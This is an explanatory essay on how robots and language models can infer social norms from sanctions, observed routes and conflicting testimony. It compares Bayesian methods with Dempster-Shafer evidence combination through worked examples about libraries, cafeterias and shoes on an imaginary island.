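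Robots often have to learn norms without asking about them. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues consider an observer that watches others move through a network of locations toward their goals. The candidate norms are obligations and prohibitions about routes, such as "never enter n", "eventually visit n" or "after c, do not go to n next".

Such candidates are hard to normalise, because several can hold at once and some are equivalent. If there are only two ways on from a location, forbidding one is the same as requiring the other. Cranefield and colleagues therefore compare each candidate separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all:

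new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

Part of the evidence comes from sanctions, such as an angry gesture after someone's step. The model has three parameters: the probability that somebody notices a violation (p_obs), the probability that they then sanction it (p_sanc), and the probability of a punishment that has nothing to do with norms (p_pun). Cranefield and colleagues set them to 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, which gives these likelihoods for a single step:

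| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the candidate norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc = 0.980 | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) = 0.020 |
| The step does not violate it | p_pun = 0.010 | 1 − p_pun = 0.990 |

If there are no norms, no step violates anything, so the bottom row always applies. When a step draws a sanction, the odds of each norm it would have violated rise by a factor of 0.980/0.010, or 98. When it draws none, those odds fall by a factor of about 50.

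These settings assume that people react to almost every violation. For whispering in a library, it may be more realistic to assume that only one violation in ten draws a reaction. A "shh" would still multiply the odds of a norm against whispering by about 11, but silence would multiply them by 0.9, so it would be very weak evidence. A robot that kept the original settings in such a library would soon conclude that whispering was acceptable.

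The rest of the evidence comes from the routes people choose. The observer knows which routes lead to a person's goal. It assumes that with probability p_comp the person picks at random among the routes that comply with the norm, and otherwise picks at random among all of them. Suppose that ten routes lead from the entrance to the exit, that four of them cross the reading room, and that p_comp is 0.99. If there is a norm against crossing the reading room, the probability that someone takes a particular one of the other six routes is 0.99 × 1/6 + 0.01 × 1/10 = 0.166. Without any norm it is 0.1, so seeing someone take that route raises the odds that the norm exists by a factor of 1.66. Five such people raise the odds by a factor of about 13. One person who crosses the reading room divides the odds by 100.

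Unlike the belief-interval learner, this observer can treat avoidance as evidence because it models the other actions people could have taken and how often they would have taken them by chance.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random network of 35 locations with seven norms. The learner adopted its 18 highest-ranked candidates, even if some were less likely than no norm. Precision is the share of the learner's routes that complied with the real norms, and recall is the share of the compliant routes that it was still willing to take. The comparison methods were one that learns from sanctions and one that learns from the states people avoid. After 20 observations, the averages over 50 runs were:

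| Probability of violation | Bayesian: precision / recall | Sanctions only | Avoided states only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian learner is far better, although the test used norms written in its own language. It also performs well when people often break the rules. But its precision of 65% means that about a third of its routes broke a real norm. This is surprising because the learner follows 18 norms when only seven exist. It probably happened partly because many of the 18 were near-duplicates, which took up places that other real norms could have filled.

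Cranefield and colleagues also tested only the ranking of norms. They chose the starting odds arbitrarily, so the final odds are not probabilities that a robot could multiply by the penalty for a violation.

*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) describes a program that does not need a list of every candidate norm in advance. The program builds norms from a grammar and moves at random from one candidate to a similar one, spending more time on those with a higher posterior probability. It can therefore search among norms too numerous and complex to score one by one.

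### Separating norms from desires

People also do things because they want to. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) give the example of a diner in an unfamiliar cafeteria who carries a tray across the room to return it. The diner may be following a norm or may just like to be tidy. Their models include both norms and desires as possible causes, with norms shared by everyone in the same setting and desires specific to each person.

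In an invented example, half of all diners like returning trays and do so 95% of the time, whether or not there is a norm. The others return theirs 70% of the time if there is a norm and 5% of the time if there isn't. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the norm exists. Seeing four different diners return their trays raises this to 0.88, but seeing the same diner do it on four days raises it only to 0.56, because that diner may just like returning trays. A robot that only counted returned trays would treat the two cases alike.

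Tan and Ong tested whether people reason this way. They gave 200 participants in the United States two illustrated stories, one about returning trays and one about dropping litter. In each, one character could follow or break a possible norm, and another could object to a breach. Some participants judged how likely the norms and desires were to begin with, and how likely each action was given those causes. Tan and Ong used these judgements to set the probabilities in their models. They then compared the models' posteriors with the judgements of other participants, who inferred norms and desires from the characters' actions.

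The favoured model lets norms influence both what people want and what they do. Its correlation with the average human judgements was 0.934 for litter and 0.944 for trays. Like the participants, the model lowered a norm's probability when someone broke the norm and raised it again when someone else objected.

The correlations are weaker evidence for which model is right. Removing desires lowered them to 0.46 for litter and 0.38 for trays. Removing norms lowered the litter correlation to 0.77 but left the tray correlation at 0.944. Two other models, one in which norms affected only desires and one in which they affected only actions, did better than the favoured model on the tray story. The main evidence for the favoured model is more direct. Participants said that a norm would change what people want, and that it would change what they do even if their wishes stayed the same. Many participants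 were sure of the norms before they saw anyone act, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people learn an unfamiliar norm.

A learner may also need to infer which people a norm covers. Suppose half the people in a building are students and half are staff, and a robot sees five people told off for the same thing, all of them students. If the norm covered everyone and both groups broke it equally often, the chance of seeing only students would be 1 in 32. In *Rational Learners and Parochial Norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed participants members of one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule. Adults and children aged seven and eight used this kind of statistical evidence to judge whether the rule also applied to the other group. Younger children tended to assume that the rule applied to both groups, whatever the evidence. Both adults and children extended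 rules to both groups more often than an unbiased Bayesian model predicted.

### Learning many norms at once

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) extends this approach to agents that plan over many steps. It adds norms to a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act step by step, change a shared environment and collect rewards. Each norm classifies an agent's history as compliant or not. In the resulting norm-augmented Markov game, each agent has a probability for every candidate norm and a penalty for violating it.

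The learner assumes that the other agents share one set of norms, know it and plan sensibly around it. For each candidate norm, it calculates the value Q of every action, which is the total reward an agent could expect after taking that action, minus any penalty for violating the norm. It assumes agents choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), so they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

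Suppose an agent walks past an apple. Eating it would be worth 1 and walking past 0, so without a norm the agent would walk past 27% of the time. If a norm lowered the value of eating by 3, to −2, the agent would walk past 88% of the time. Seeing the agent walk past therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3. Giving up an apparent reward is evidence of a norm even if nobody is punished, and the experiments include no sanctions.

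In the simulated world, agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. One learner considered 68 candidate norms while watching three experienced agents for 300 steps. The agents followed five of these norms, including a prohibition on taking apples from someone else's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. The learner acquired most of the five within the 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error need millions. The main exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the learner counted the failures as evidence against the duty. Its average probability for that norm was only 0.4 at the end.

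Oldenburg and Tan counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95. They also varied the number of norms in force. The last column below is an estimate derived from their averages:

| Norms in force | Recall | Precision | False norms learned, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 9 |

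With five norms in force, the learner found about four of them and also learned about nine that did not exist. If its probabilities were well calibrated, at least 95% of the norms it learned would be real, but only 32% were. More observation did not help, since 47% had been real after a quarter of the episode. A robot that weights penalties for violations by such probabilities would give up useful actions to respect norms that nobody holds.

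Oldenburg and Tan attribute some of the false norms to the learner updating each norm separately, as if it were the only one. It does this because 68 candidates make 2^68 possible sets of norms, far too many to track. But some candidates overlap. For example, an agent that cleans the river whenever it is 30% dirty behaves much like one with a threshold of 40%. Suppose each of these two norms starts at a probability of 0.1, and the observed cleaning is 1,000 times as likely if at least one of them holds. Separate updates raise both to 0.99, whereas a joint update would raise each to only about 0.52 because either norm is enough to explain the cleaning, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

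The learner also inferred false norms from situations that rarely arose. It concluded that agents were not allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the river seldom got that dirty because the agents cleaned it regularly. Avoiding a situation is evidence of a prohibition only if agents would otherwise have had a reason to enter it. Cranefield and colleagues' observer is partly protected from this error because it compares each route with the alternatives that lead to the same goal.

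False norms may also spread, because a robot that obeys an imaginary rule gives everyone who watches it, including other robots, a reason to believe the rule exists. In another experiment, three learners began with no established norms, followed the ones they thought might hold and learned from each other. They converged on a shared set of norms, but many of those norms served no purpose.

### A robot that learns who owns what

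*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) makes less use of Bayes' rule. Its system runs on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, and learns when it may pick up, collect or throw away objects. It finds the norms by rule induction, a search for simple rules that cover the forbidden cases and leave out the allowed ones. Its probabilities are about the facts the norms apply to, mainly who owns each object.

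If a robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule "do not throw away owned objects" gives the prohibition on throwing it away a value of 0.75. Whether the robot obeys depends on a threshold set by the user.

Bayes' rule lets the robot reason in the other direction, from a prohibition to an owner:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot gives the wallet a 30% chance of having an owner, and a person stops the robot from throwing it away. If the robot's only rule about throwing things away forbids it for owned objects, the probability of an owner rises to 1. Now suppose another rule forbids throwing away red objects, and poor light leaves a 40% chance that the wallet is red. Then P(forbidden) is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the probability of an owner rises only to 0.3/0.58, or 0.52.

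The person's objection might also reveal a rule that the robot doesn't have. A full Bayesian treatment would compare all combinations of rules and owners, but Tan and colleagues had no principled way to set a prior over rules, so they used a cut-off. If more than 10% of the instructions conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and revises its estimates of ownership. A robot faces a similar choice when it is unsure of its context, since a reprimand could mean that its norm is wrong or that it has misidentified the room.

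They tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. When the robot knew the owners and received a permission or prohibition for every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. With uncertain ownership and instructions for only a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 76%. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58% of the time.

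In another test, the robot had to throw away everything it was allowed to and was corrected after each mistake. It averaged 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. That baseline is very weak, since a robot that refused to throw anything away would have made only five. In the corresponding block-collecting task, learning beat both simple policies, with 6.3 mistakes against 8.75 for always acting and about 11 for always refusing.

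The published results don't show a benefit from the Bayesian step. Ownership estimates were 90.4% accurate without it and 89.7% with it, because in this test the robot learned the owners' names along with the permissions. Tan and colleagues say that the step finds the right owners when the robot receives only permissions, but they don't report the figures.

### Language models that state a norm and their confidence

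A language model can generate candidate norms in ordinary words, without a predefined list or grammar. Two benchmarks from late 2026 test how well this works with norms too arbitrary for a model to have learned in training.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) places a model as a newcomer in a simulated community with one hidden norm out of 50, such as "leave only by the left door" or a zigzag rule for queueing. Any violation immediately triggers a red cross that everyone can see. For 200 steps, the model chooses actions and writes down its current hypothesis about the norm, with a confidence from 0 to 1. It then has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

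Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of test episodes in the familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of the difficulty lies in working out the norm. Human participants succeeded in 88% of episodes, counting only the best performance for each of 25 norms.

The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesised that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and none received a cross. Since every violation in NormGym brings a cross, a Bayesian learner would have dropped the hypothesis after the first such move. GPT-5.6 Sol revised the hypothesis only after receiving a cross itself.

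The models also learned too many rules, as Oldenburg and Tan's learner did. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when only one was in force. Of the rules in its final hypotheses, 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated general instructions for the task.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a small language model can learn conversational norms. The model joins two others to discuss exam questions. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or replacing "and" with an invented word. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer could hardly learn the norms from a memory of past discussions alone, so Wynn and colleagues added separate modules that infer the norm and edit its messages to fit.

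The modules were poor at telling norms from habits. They also copied the other agents' personal quirks, which nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The modules were no more selective under a strict word limit, even though copying long-winded habits used up scarce words. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms it had already mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. It kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms.

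One of Wynn and colleagues' modules also lists "uncertainty gaps", which are specific open questions about the norm. These could be more useful to a robot than a number, because a gap such as "does the symbol have to come first?" suggests what to test next. In a trial with six norms, the module followed the norm 20.0% of the time. When it also had to report numerical confidence, the rate was 20.9%, a negligible change given a standard error of about 15 points. The confidence scores appeared in later prompts, but no rule made the module act differently when they were low.

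Neither paper reports whether the stated confidence tracks accuracy, and until someone checks, there is no good reason to treat a score of 0.8 as a probability. Li and colleagues already have most of the data needed to check. At every step of every run, they collected a confidence score with each hypothesis and had a language model rate how well the hypotheses matched the true norm. Even after such a check, the scores would still be hard to use, because each one covers a whole hypothesis. If a model writes down four rules with a confidence of 0.8, the score doesn't show which rule is doubtful.

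A language model could instead supply the candidate norms, with their probabilities calculated by Bayes' rule. Oldenburg and Tan make a similar suggestion, in which a language model provides the prior over norms. In the discussion task, the robot would list the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" as separate candidate norms and record which of its messages received a proper reply. If it left out the star and the others still answered, the odds of a star norm would fall by a factor of about 50, based on Cranefield and colleagues' table.

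## Combining conflicting testimony, and the dispute over priors

People often tell a robot about norms directly, and they often contradict each other. The robot then has to decide how far to trust each speaker and what to conclude from their combined testimony. Dempster's rule is the standard method for combining testimony in Dempster-Shafer theory, but the 2017 norm-learning algorithm uses averaging instead.

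In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) built a system that learns norms from English sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom" and uses Dempster's rule to combine conflicting sentences. In 2024, they developed the approach into a formal theory of learning norms from testimony.

### Two islanders disagree about shoes

Their running example is set on an imaginary island. A visitor's friend Mary, who lives there, whispers to the visitor in the library that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, a barista named Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put on shoes. The visitor wants to know the islanders' norm.

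The frame of discernment has the usual three members: wearing shoes in public is obligatory, optional or forbidden. Mary's remark rules out "obligatory" but not the other two. The visitor considers her 90% reliable and so gives {optional, forbidden} a mass of 0.9. The other 0.1 goes to the whole frame, because an unreliable remark is no evidence either way. Demarcus was under pressure from his boss, so the visitor assigns only 0.3 to {obligatory} based on his order, and 0.7 to the whole frame.

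Dempster's rule multiplies each of Mary's masses by each of Demarcus's. It gives every product to the answers that the two sets have in common:

| | Demarcus: {obligatory}, 0.3 | Demarcus: whole frame, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mary: {optional, forbidden}, 0.9 | contradiction, 0.27 | {optional, forbidden}, 0.63 |
| Mary: whole frame, 0.1 | {obligatory}, 0.03 | whole frame, 0.07 |

The sets in the top left cell have no answer in common, so its 0.27 is the conflict between the speakers, written K. The rule discards it and divides everything else by the remaining 0.73. In general:

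m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs with A ∩ B = C] / (1 − K)

The result is 0.86 for {optional, forbidden}, 0.04 for {obligatory} and 0.10 for the whole frame. The belief that shoes are not required is 0.86, and its plausibility is 0.96. "Optional" and "forbidden" each have the interval [0, 0.96] on their own. The visitor can be fairly sure that going barefoot is acceptable but cannot tell whether wearing shoes is.

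The two reliabilities matter a great deal, and the theory's account of them is its weakest part. In the theory, hearers estimate a speaker's reliability by introspection, asking themselves how often they would say what they really think in that situation. A new robot has no such experience, as the two researchers acknowledge. It could keep a record of how often similar speakers turned out to be right, but to check this it would need some other way to find out what the norms were.

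### What a combination rule should guarantee

The 2024 theory sets six requirements, or axioms, for combining testimony:

- **Agreement.** The result depends on what the statements have in common, so speakers who agree strengthen each other.
- **Order.** Hearing Demarcus before Mary makes no difference.
- **Grouping.** The robot can combine statements one by one or in batches, with the same result.
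- **Repetition.** Combining a statement with itself changes nothing.
- **No dictator.** No speaker's testimony completely wipes out another's.
- **Consistency.** Two incompatible statuses never both count as the community's norm.

Dempster's rule meets the requirements on agreement, order and grouping. It fails on repetition, because a visitor who thought about Mary's remark twice and combined it with itself would raise the belief from 0.9 to 0.99. It also allows dictators, because if Mary were 100% reliable, every product involving Demarcus's {obligatory} would be a contradiction and his order would have no effect on the result.

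The theory makes two changes to deal with this. If a statement leaves no mass on the whole frame, the robot scales the statement's masses down and moves a small amount, 0.1 by default, to the whole frame. The robot also records which statements have gone into each result. If one result includes every statement in another, the robot keeps the fuller one. If the two share no statements, it applies Dempster's rule, and if they overlap only in part, the combination is undefined. For example, if two robots had both heard Demarcus, but each had also heard someone the other had not, they could not merge their conclusions without going back to the individual statements.

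The record prevents a single remark from being counted twice, but if Mary says the same thing again on Tuesday, it counts as new, independent evidence. The two researchers suggest using only each person's latest statement. This would stop one islander from deciding the outcome through repetition, but ten islanders repeating the same rumour would still be counted as independent sources.

The theory treats a status as the community's norm if the centre of its interval is at least 0.9, an arbitrary threshold. "Not required" narrowly passes, with a centre of 0.91, but would fail if the visitor thought Demarcus 40% reliable instead of 30%. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

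Like any threshold above 0.5, this one ensures consistency, because "obligatory" and "forbidden" cannot both pass. If "obligatory" passes, its belief and plausibility add up to more than 1. Plausibility is 1 minus the belief in "not obligatory", so the belief in "obligatory" must exceed the belief in "not obligatory". "Forbidden" is one way of being not obligatory, so its belief is also lower than that of "obligatory". If "forbidden" passed too, the same argument would make its belief the higher of the two, which is a contradiction. The 2017 algorithm does not guarantee consistency.

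Consistency does not ensure that any status passes. In an example from Olson and Forbus, two people or signs indicate that eating on the bus is optional, two that it is forbidden and one that it is obligatory. Each statement has a mass of 0.9, and "optional" and "forbidden" both get the interval [0.47, 0.48]. Almost no mass remains uncommitted, but the robot still can't tell which status is right.

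### The same testimony under Bayes' rule

A Bayesian visitor needs a prior and a model of what each speaker would say under each norm. Suppose a reliable speaker reports the norm correctly, while an unreliable one would have said the same thing whatever the norm was. The second case could describe Demarcus, who may have shouted just to please his boss. Mary's remark has a probability of 1 if shoes are not required and 0.1 if they are, so it multiplies the odds of "not required" by 10. Demarcus's order has a probability of 0.7 if shoes are not required and 1 if they are, so it multiplies those odds by 0.7. Together, the two statements multiply the odds by 7.

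*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) gives a formula that produces the same factors directly from the masses. The likelihood of an answer is the total mass of all sets that contain it. For Mary's remark, "optional" gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and "obligatory" gets 0.1.

The model of unreliable speakers also makes a difference. If they choose at random between "you have to" and "you don't have to", Mary's remark multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and Demarcus's order by 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. The combined factor is then about 10. The posteriors for "not required" are:

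| Prior for "not required" | Unreliable speakers say the same whatever the norm | Unreliable speakers choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A visitor from a country where shoes are nearly always compulsory might start at 0.1 and would be undecided after hearing both islanders. Dempster's rule gives every visitor who starts without evidence of their own the same interval, [0.86, 0.96]. The posterior in the middle column lies in that interval only if the prior is between 0.47 and 0.77.

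The masses are the same in both columns, so the belief interval cannot reflect what unreliable speakers tend to say. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, shows this with an example in which a spy reports whether an enemy will attack at dawn. The spy uses code 1 with probability 1/3 and code 2 with probability 2/3, and sends the message "BANANA". The message means "unable to tell" in code 1 and "no attack" in code 2, so the belief that there will be no attack is 2/3.

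Laskey then changes code 1 so that "BANANA" can mean either "no attack" or "unable to tell". The belief is still 2/3, because the message still proves nothing in code 1. But a spy who had learned that there would be no attack would now send "BANANA" in either code, so by Bayes' rule the message multiplies the odds of "no attack" against "unable to tell" by 3 instead of 2. Defenders of belief functions can reply that nobody has given a probability for what the spy saw. But a robot that has watched baristas with and without their bosses present would waste useful information if it ignored what they say under pressure.

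### When speakers contradict each other almost completely

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, in works including *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, two doctors are each almost certain of a different diagnosis, and each gives a third diagnosis a 1% chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the third diagnosis certain.

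The same thing can happen with shoes. One islander's testimony puts 0.99 on "obligatory" and 0.01 on "optional", and another's puts 0.99 on "forbidden" and 0.01 on "optional". They share only "optional", with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict is 0.9999, and dividing by the remaining 0.0001 gives "optional" a belief of 1, so the robot becomes certain of a status that both islanders thought very unlikely.

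Bayes' rule would give the same answer if the robot used these numbers as likelihoods. A likelihood of zero for "forbidden" means that the islander could not have made the statement if shoes were forbidden, and no later evidence can overcome that. Each islander rules out the other's favourite, so only "optional" is left. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* (Boivin, 2022) reports a related argument by Rolf Haenni from 2005, that the surprising result comes mainly from how the example models the situation and not from a failure of the rule.

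Leaving some mass on the whole frame removes the zeros. With the default of 0.1, the combined intervals are:

| Status | Without the reserve | With 0.1 on the whole frame |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | [0, 0] | [0.47, 0.52] |
| Optional | [1, 1] | [0.01, 0.06] |
| Forbidden | [0, 0] | [0.47, 0.52] |

This is much more sensible, and no status passes the 0.9 threshold. But how well the repair works depends on the size of the reserve. With only 0.00001 on the whole frame, "optional" would still have a belief of about 0.83. The 2024 theory adjusts a statement only if it leaves exactly zero on the whole frame, so it would leave this one unchanged. Requiring a minimum reserve for every statement would fix this problem.

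Other repairs change what happens to the conflict. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several, and treats high conflict as a problem that still needs work. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflicting mass to the whole frame. For Mary and Demarcus, this widens the interval for "not required" from [0.86, 0.96] to [0.63, 0.97]. A rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gives each conflicting product to the set of answers that either speaker supports. In the extreme example, this puts 0.98 on {obligatory, forbidden}, so the robot concludes that one islander is probably right without deciding which. That seems the best summary of what they said. But when this rule combines several statements in pairs, the result can depend on how they are grouped, which breaks one of the axioms.

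### Can a robot do without priors?

Olson and Forbus consider the most obvious advantage of Dempster-Shafer theory over Bayesian methods to be that it needs no priors, since it is unclear where a robot would get them for norms. In their later theory, they add that people's beliefs about norms are hidden, so we can't observe and count them as we can the results of dice rolls.

Shafer makes a stronger case in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, a reply to critics. In his example, a witness called Betty says that a tree has fallen on his car. Similar witnesses have been reliable 90% of the time, so he has a 90% degree of belief that it is true. Past experience supports that figure, although none of those witnesses ever mentioned a tree or his car. Similarly, a robot may have plenty of evidence about how often people tell the truth in libraries but none about footwear on this island,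 and it can use the probabilities it has without making up the others.

An even prior is also hard to define because it depends on how the options are divided. The prior for "not required" is 0.5 if "required" and "not required" are equally likely, but 0.67 if "obligatory", "optional" and "forbidden" are equally likely. A Dempster-Shafer model can avoid this choice by putting all the mass on the whole frame.

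Bayesians can reply that visitors usually know something about norms elsewhere. Suppose a robot has been to 20 towns and shoes were compulsory in 18 of them. It can treat the share of towns with this norm like an endorsement rate. Starting from a flat distribution, the probability that the next town requires shoes is 19/22, or 0.86. Mary and Demarcus's testimony would then raise the probability of "not required" from 0.14 to 0.525. If the robot had seen only one town, where shoes were compulsory, the same testimony would raise that probability from 0.33 to 0.78. This kind of prior is called hierarchical, and its influence grows with the robot's experience.

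The reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 are also probabilities about what people secretly think, which weakens the argument about hidden minds. The 2024 theory lets hearers estimate these reliabilities by assuming that other people are like themselves. If a hearer may assume that islanders lie about as often as people at home, the hearer could also assume that the two groups' norms are somewhat similar.

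Instead of relying on one prior, a robot can use a set of them and update each. With priors from 0.1 to 0.9, the posterior for "not required" ranges from 0.44 to 0.98. If the set includes every prior from 0 to 1, the posterior also ranges from 0 to 1, however much ordinary testimony the robot receives. The robot therefore has to exclude some priors before it can learn anything, and Shafer doubts that people often have the knowledge to set such limits. Smith (2022) argues that belief functions are better than sets of probabilities at making degrees of belief respect the evidence.

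The other main argument for belief functions is that people speak ambiguously. A mass on {optional, forbidden} represents exactly what Mary's "you don't have to" leaves open. Silence can be ambiguous too. In Olson and Forbus's example, a child in a restaurant sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. The silence could mean that throwing them is optional or even expected.

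A Bayesian would ask how likely Mary was to say those words under each norm. If shoes were forbidden, she would probably have said "you can't wear shoes here", because a visitor would need to know that. Suppose her remark has a likelihood of 1 if shoes are optional, 0.2 if they are forbidden and 0.1 if they are obligatory. With equal priors and the earlier model of Demarcus, the posteriors are 0.74 for optional, 0.15 for forbidden and 0.11 for obligatory. The Bayesian visitor has a good idea of whether shoes are allowed, while the Dempster-Shafer belief intervals for "optional" and "forbidden" are still identical.

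The 2022 system already reasons this way in one case. It interprets "you can eat on the bus" to mean that eating is optional, because a speaker who thought it obligatory would have said so. By the same logic, "you don't have to" should count mainly as evidence for "optional". Assigning mass to a set is most useful when the robot has no idea how people choose their words. Once it has data on their word choices, it can build that data into likelihoods.

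### Bounds on a probability, or the weight of evidence

Part of the dispute is about what a belief interval means. In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) explain that an interval may give the lowest and highest values a probability could have, or it may describe what a body of evidence supports. They argue that Dempster's rule makes sense only under the second reading, and that many of the theory's known problems come from confusing the two.

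The shoes example shows why the rule does not work for probability bounds. If [0.86, 0.96] were the range of possible probabilities for "not required", every reasonable prior should lead to a posterior inside it, but a prior of 0.1 leads to 0.44. Without any information about the prior, the true bounds would be 0 and 1.

A puzzle about three prisoners makes the problem clearer, because its prior is known. In the version Fagin and Halpern use, two of prisoners a, b and c will be executed, and the third, chosen at random, will receive a pardon. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If c is the one pardoned, the jailer has to name b. If a is the one pardoned, he can name either b or c, and nobody knows how he chooses. Let q be the probability that he names b in that case. The probability that a will live is then

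q / (1 + q)

This is 0 if q is 0, and 1/2 if q is 1. Fagin and Halpern's conditioning rule gives the interval [0, 1/2]. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as if the jailer were certain to name b whenever he could.

If the jailer had named c, Dempster's rule would also have given 1/2. Prisoner a's belief that he will live therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. Pearl objects that a belief should lie between the values it would take after each possible answer. An agent that broke this principle could raise its expected payoff just by imagining an answer, and might pay for useless information.

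Shafer replies that Dempster's rule does not apply here. The rule requires independent sources and no systematic bias in how they interact, but the jailer never names the prisoner who asks. He also finds Pearl's principle convincing only when someone knows in advance which answers are possible. These conditions are hard for a robot to meet, because people may also select what they say. For example, an islander may avoid embarrassing a guest, or a friend may mention only surprising norms.

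Fagin and Halpern's conditioning avoids the false precision, but it loses some information at each step, so learning two facts one after the other can give a different interval from learning them together. Used on its own, this conditioning would break the axioms on order and grouping.

On the evidence reading, the result for Mary and Demarcus is easy to interpret. Before the visitor considers whether their statements are compatible, there are four possible cases: both speakers are reliable (0.27), only Mary is (0.63), only Demarcus is (0.03), or neither is (0.07). If the island has a single norm, they can't both be right, so the visitor rules out the first case and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. There is then an 86% chance that the testimony establishes that shoes are not required, 4% that it establishes that they are, and 10% that it establishes nothing.

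Pearl calls this the "probability of provability" and asks why anyone should want it. An engineer deciding whether to replace a component needs the probability that it is faulty, not the probability that the evidence proves it faulty. Similarly, a barefoot robot breaks the norm if shoes are required, whatever Mary's remark proved. Shafer answers that the probability Pearl wants sometimes does not exist, because nobody has enough information to construct it. Even then, the robot must decide whether to wear shoes, and the probability of a proof does not measure how likely it is to break the norm.

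Pearl sees one good use for belief functions, which is to record what people say before converting it into likelihoods. Someone who says they are "only 20% sure" that shoes are compulsory usually wants the listener to take the idea more seriously. A mass of 0.2 on {obligatory} represents this directly, and Pearl's formula converts it into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, in favour of "obligatory". The robot would still use masses for ambiguous speech, where they are convenient, but end up with a probability that depends explicitly on its prior.

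### One norm or a divided community

However, Mary and Demarcus could both be sincere, since she may think shoes are unnecessary while he thinks they are essential. The 2024 theory rules this out by assuming that whatever a member of a group believes, the group believes too. Dempster's rule then has to treat a difference of opinion as a contradiction about a single answer.

The effect grows with the number of speakers. Suppose patrons tell a robot whether talking is permitted in the library, and each statement has a reliability of 0.3. The table compares Dempster's rule with the averaging update, using the "proportional" weights that count every answer equally:

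| Patrons who say it is permitted | Dempster's rule | Averaging update |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | [0.64, 0.73] | [0.55, 0.64] |
| 60 of 100 | about [0.999, 0.999] | [0.59, 0.60] |
| 510 of 1,000 | about [0.999, 0.999] | [0.51, 0.51] |

With many speakers, the result of Dempster's rule depends almost entirely on how many more people say yes than no. A lead of 20 makes the robot practically certain, even if the community is almost evenly split. The averaging update instead gives the share of speakers who endorse the norm.

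Using endorsement rates as masses makes matters worse. Suppose two surveys each find that 60% of patrons accept talking, and a robot stores each as a mass of 0.6 for "permitted" and 0.4 for "forbidden". Dempster's rule combines them into 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, although pooling the two surveys would still give 60%. Wang (1994), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argues that there is a general inconsistency between two of the theory's claims: that probabilities are a special kind of belief function, and that Dempster's rule can combine any belief functions based on distinct evidence.

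Bayes' rule leads to the same near-certainty if the robot treats each patron as an independent witness and the hypotheses are "talking is permitted" and "talking is forbidden". Near-certainty is reasonable if the question is about an official rule but not if it is about what patrons accept, so the choice of question matters more here than the choice of formalism.

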